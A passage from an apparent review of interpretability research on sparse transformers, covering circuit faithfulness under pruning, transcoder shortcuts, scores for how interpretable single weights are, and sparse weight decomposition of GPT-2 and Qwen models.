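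Gao and colleagues replaced a deleted node's activation with its average, while Drori set it to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori suspects that averages might have been more faithful, but they gave circuits of about 100 nodes even for the simple task of choosing "he" or "she". A commenter on the post, who appears to be on Gao's team because they mention "our experiments", was surprised because they had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The commenter also called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour after pruning "very crisp".

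Another possible cause is the normalisation before the final logits, which divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose twenty nodes each add 1 in the direction of the correct token, and the whole vector has a length of 40. After normalisation, their total contribution is 20/40 = 0.5. If a pruned circuit keeps two of these nodes and little else, the vector might have a length of 4, so the two nodes contribute 2/4 = 0.5, as much as all twenty did before. When Drori kept the divisor at its original value, which would give 2/40 = 0.05 in this example, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in one model but worse in another.

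Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. The circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the activations an explanation treats as irrelevant with values from other text, instead of fixing them at an average. They defended averaging by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for a set of nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for the rare sets for which they help. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao nevertheless counts the work as progress toward "increasingly simple and rigorously-faithful circuits".

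A second commenter on Drori's post proposed a harder test. After the researcher has chosen a circuit, an adversary chooses which of the other nodes to delete to make the loss as high as possible. In the example with "when", the adversary would leave the cancelling node in place, and the nonsense circuit would fail. The adversary has to make the same deletions across a whole batch of text, since otherwise it could exploit random noise and break faithful circuits too.

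Like pruning, transcoders can produce short but unfaithful explanations. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer using sparse features. Anthropic gives a toy example in which a transcoder learned a feature for one data point, although the network it imitated computed absolute values and treated that point like any other. A cross-layer transcoder can also send a feature's output directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a small logical network whose true circuit was known, such a transcoder could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement.

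### What a single weight is for

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights without using circuits or tasks. They deleted one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. They then gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote short Python rules describing them, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

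To score a rule, they compared the loss of the full model, L₀, with three others. L₁ is the loss when the weight is missing everywhere, L₂ when it is present only where the rule applies, and L₃ when it is present only where the rule does not apply. Two quantities follow:

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

If L₀ is 2.0000, L₁ is 2.0010, L₂ is 2.0001 and L₃ is 2.0009, recovery is 0.9 and inverse is 0.1. The rule then covers most of the places where the weight matters and few where it doesn't. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.9, and a weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. The rule may apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

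They tested Gao and colleagues' code model, one of Drori's sparse models, Drori's ordinary model, and the smallest Pythia model. The strictest measure scores each rule on ten new samples of text and requires the average to be reliably high.

| Model | Same text that produced the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
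| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. By the strictest measure, the sparse model had about six times as many interpretable weights as the other. This supports sparse training without relying on the pruning that Drori criticised. The four models also ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules, though the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

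Sparsity may help partly by making each weight more important. In the sparse models, many weights changed the loss by at least 0.0001 when deleted, and about a quarter of those were interpretable. The ordinary models had very few weights with effects that large. A rule for one of their weights has to describe a much fainter pattern, which random variation between texts can easily hide. The low scores therefore show that explaining single weights is a poor way to understand ordinary models, but they don't show that those models compute less meaningful things.

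Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the test. Some may have a clear role that the rules could not express, because they mostly covered a token and its immediate neighbours. A rule for "inside an unfinished string" or "refers to a person" would have been hard to write. The successful rules specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

Single weights can be more specific than the neurons they belong to. One neuron in the code model responds mainly to numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. Editing one weight might therefore be a better way to change how the model treats three-digit numbers than editing the whole neuron. The inverse score gives some idea of the side effects, since a low value means that deleting the weight does little net harm where its rule does not apply.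 Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test edits designed to change a behaviour.

### Adding sparse connections after training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried to get sparse connections from an ordinary model without training a sparse one from scratch. (They are a different group from the Yan and colleagues who developed DecPO.) They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

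W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit. The unit reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in A and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in B. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the layer's outputs on a small sample of text, subject to a limit on the total number of nonzero entries.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, then compared the resulting circuits with circuits from a transcoder. On tasks such as choosing a pronoun, their circuits needed fewer edges to preserve the same amount of the behaviour. Their method also needed less than 1% of the transcoder's training text. Circuits from two exact factorisations of the same matrix, which had no zeros, needed more edges than theirs, so the sparse connections helped reduce the number of edges, not just the division into new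 units.

They selected units by their estimated effect on the answer and tested the selection on new prompts. Because they did not search for the set with the lowest loss, the selected units are less likely to produce a behaviour that the model lacks. However, the tests compare each circuit with the factorised replacement, not the original model.

Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated. The language-modelling loss was 3.90 after the replacement, and adjusting the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The factorised model used about 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training text, while the model trained from scratch used 2.9 billion.

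On two of four tasks, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch impaired the behaviour about as much as removing those found in the factorised model. On the other two, removing the from-scratch model's circuits had almost no effect or improved the answers. These results are weak evidence about the models of Gao and colleagues, because the from-scratch model here kept about a third of its weights, rather than one in a thousand, and had no activation sparsity.

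Sparse weights alone may not simplify a trained network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular. Yan and colleagues also caution against assuming that each of their units is independent or monosemantic. When they inspected six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names.

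They also used one unit to edit the original GPT-2. After "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the logit of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, which increased the ratio of their probabilities by about 24%. On seven unrelated prompts, the average KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions was 0.00004. Edits using a random unit or a standard fine-tuning method changed these predictions more for a similar change in the answer. An edit built directly from the model's activations on the target prompt, without sparse units, was even more precise.
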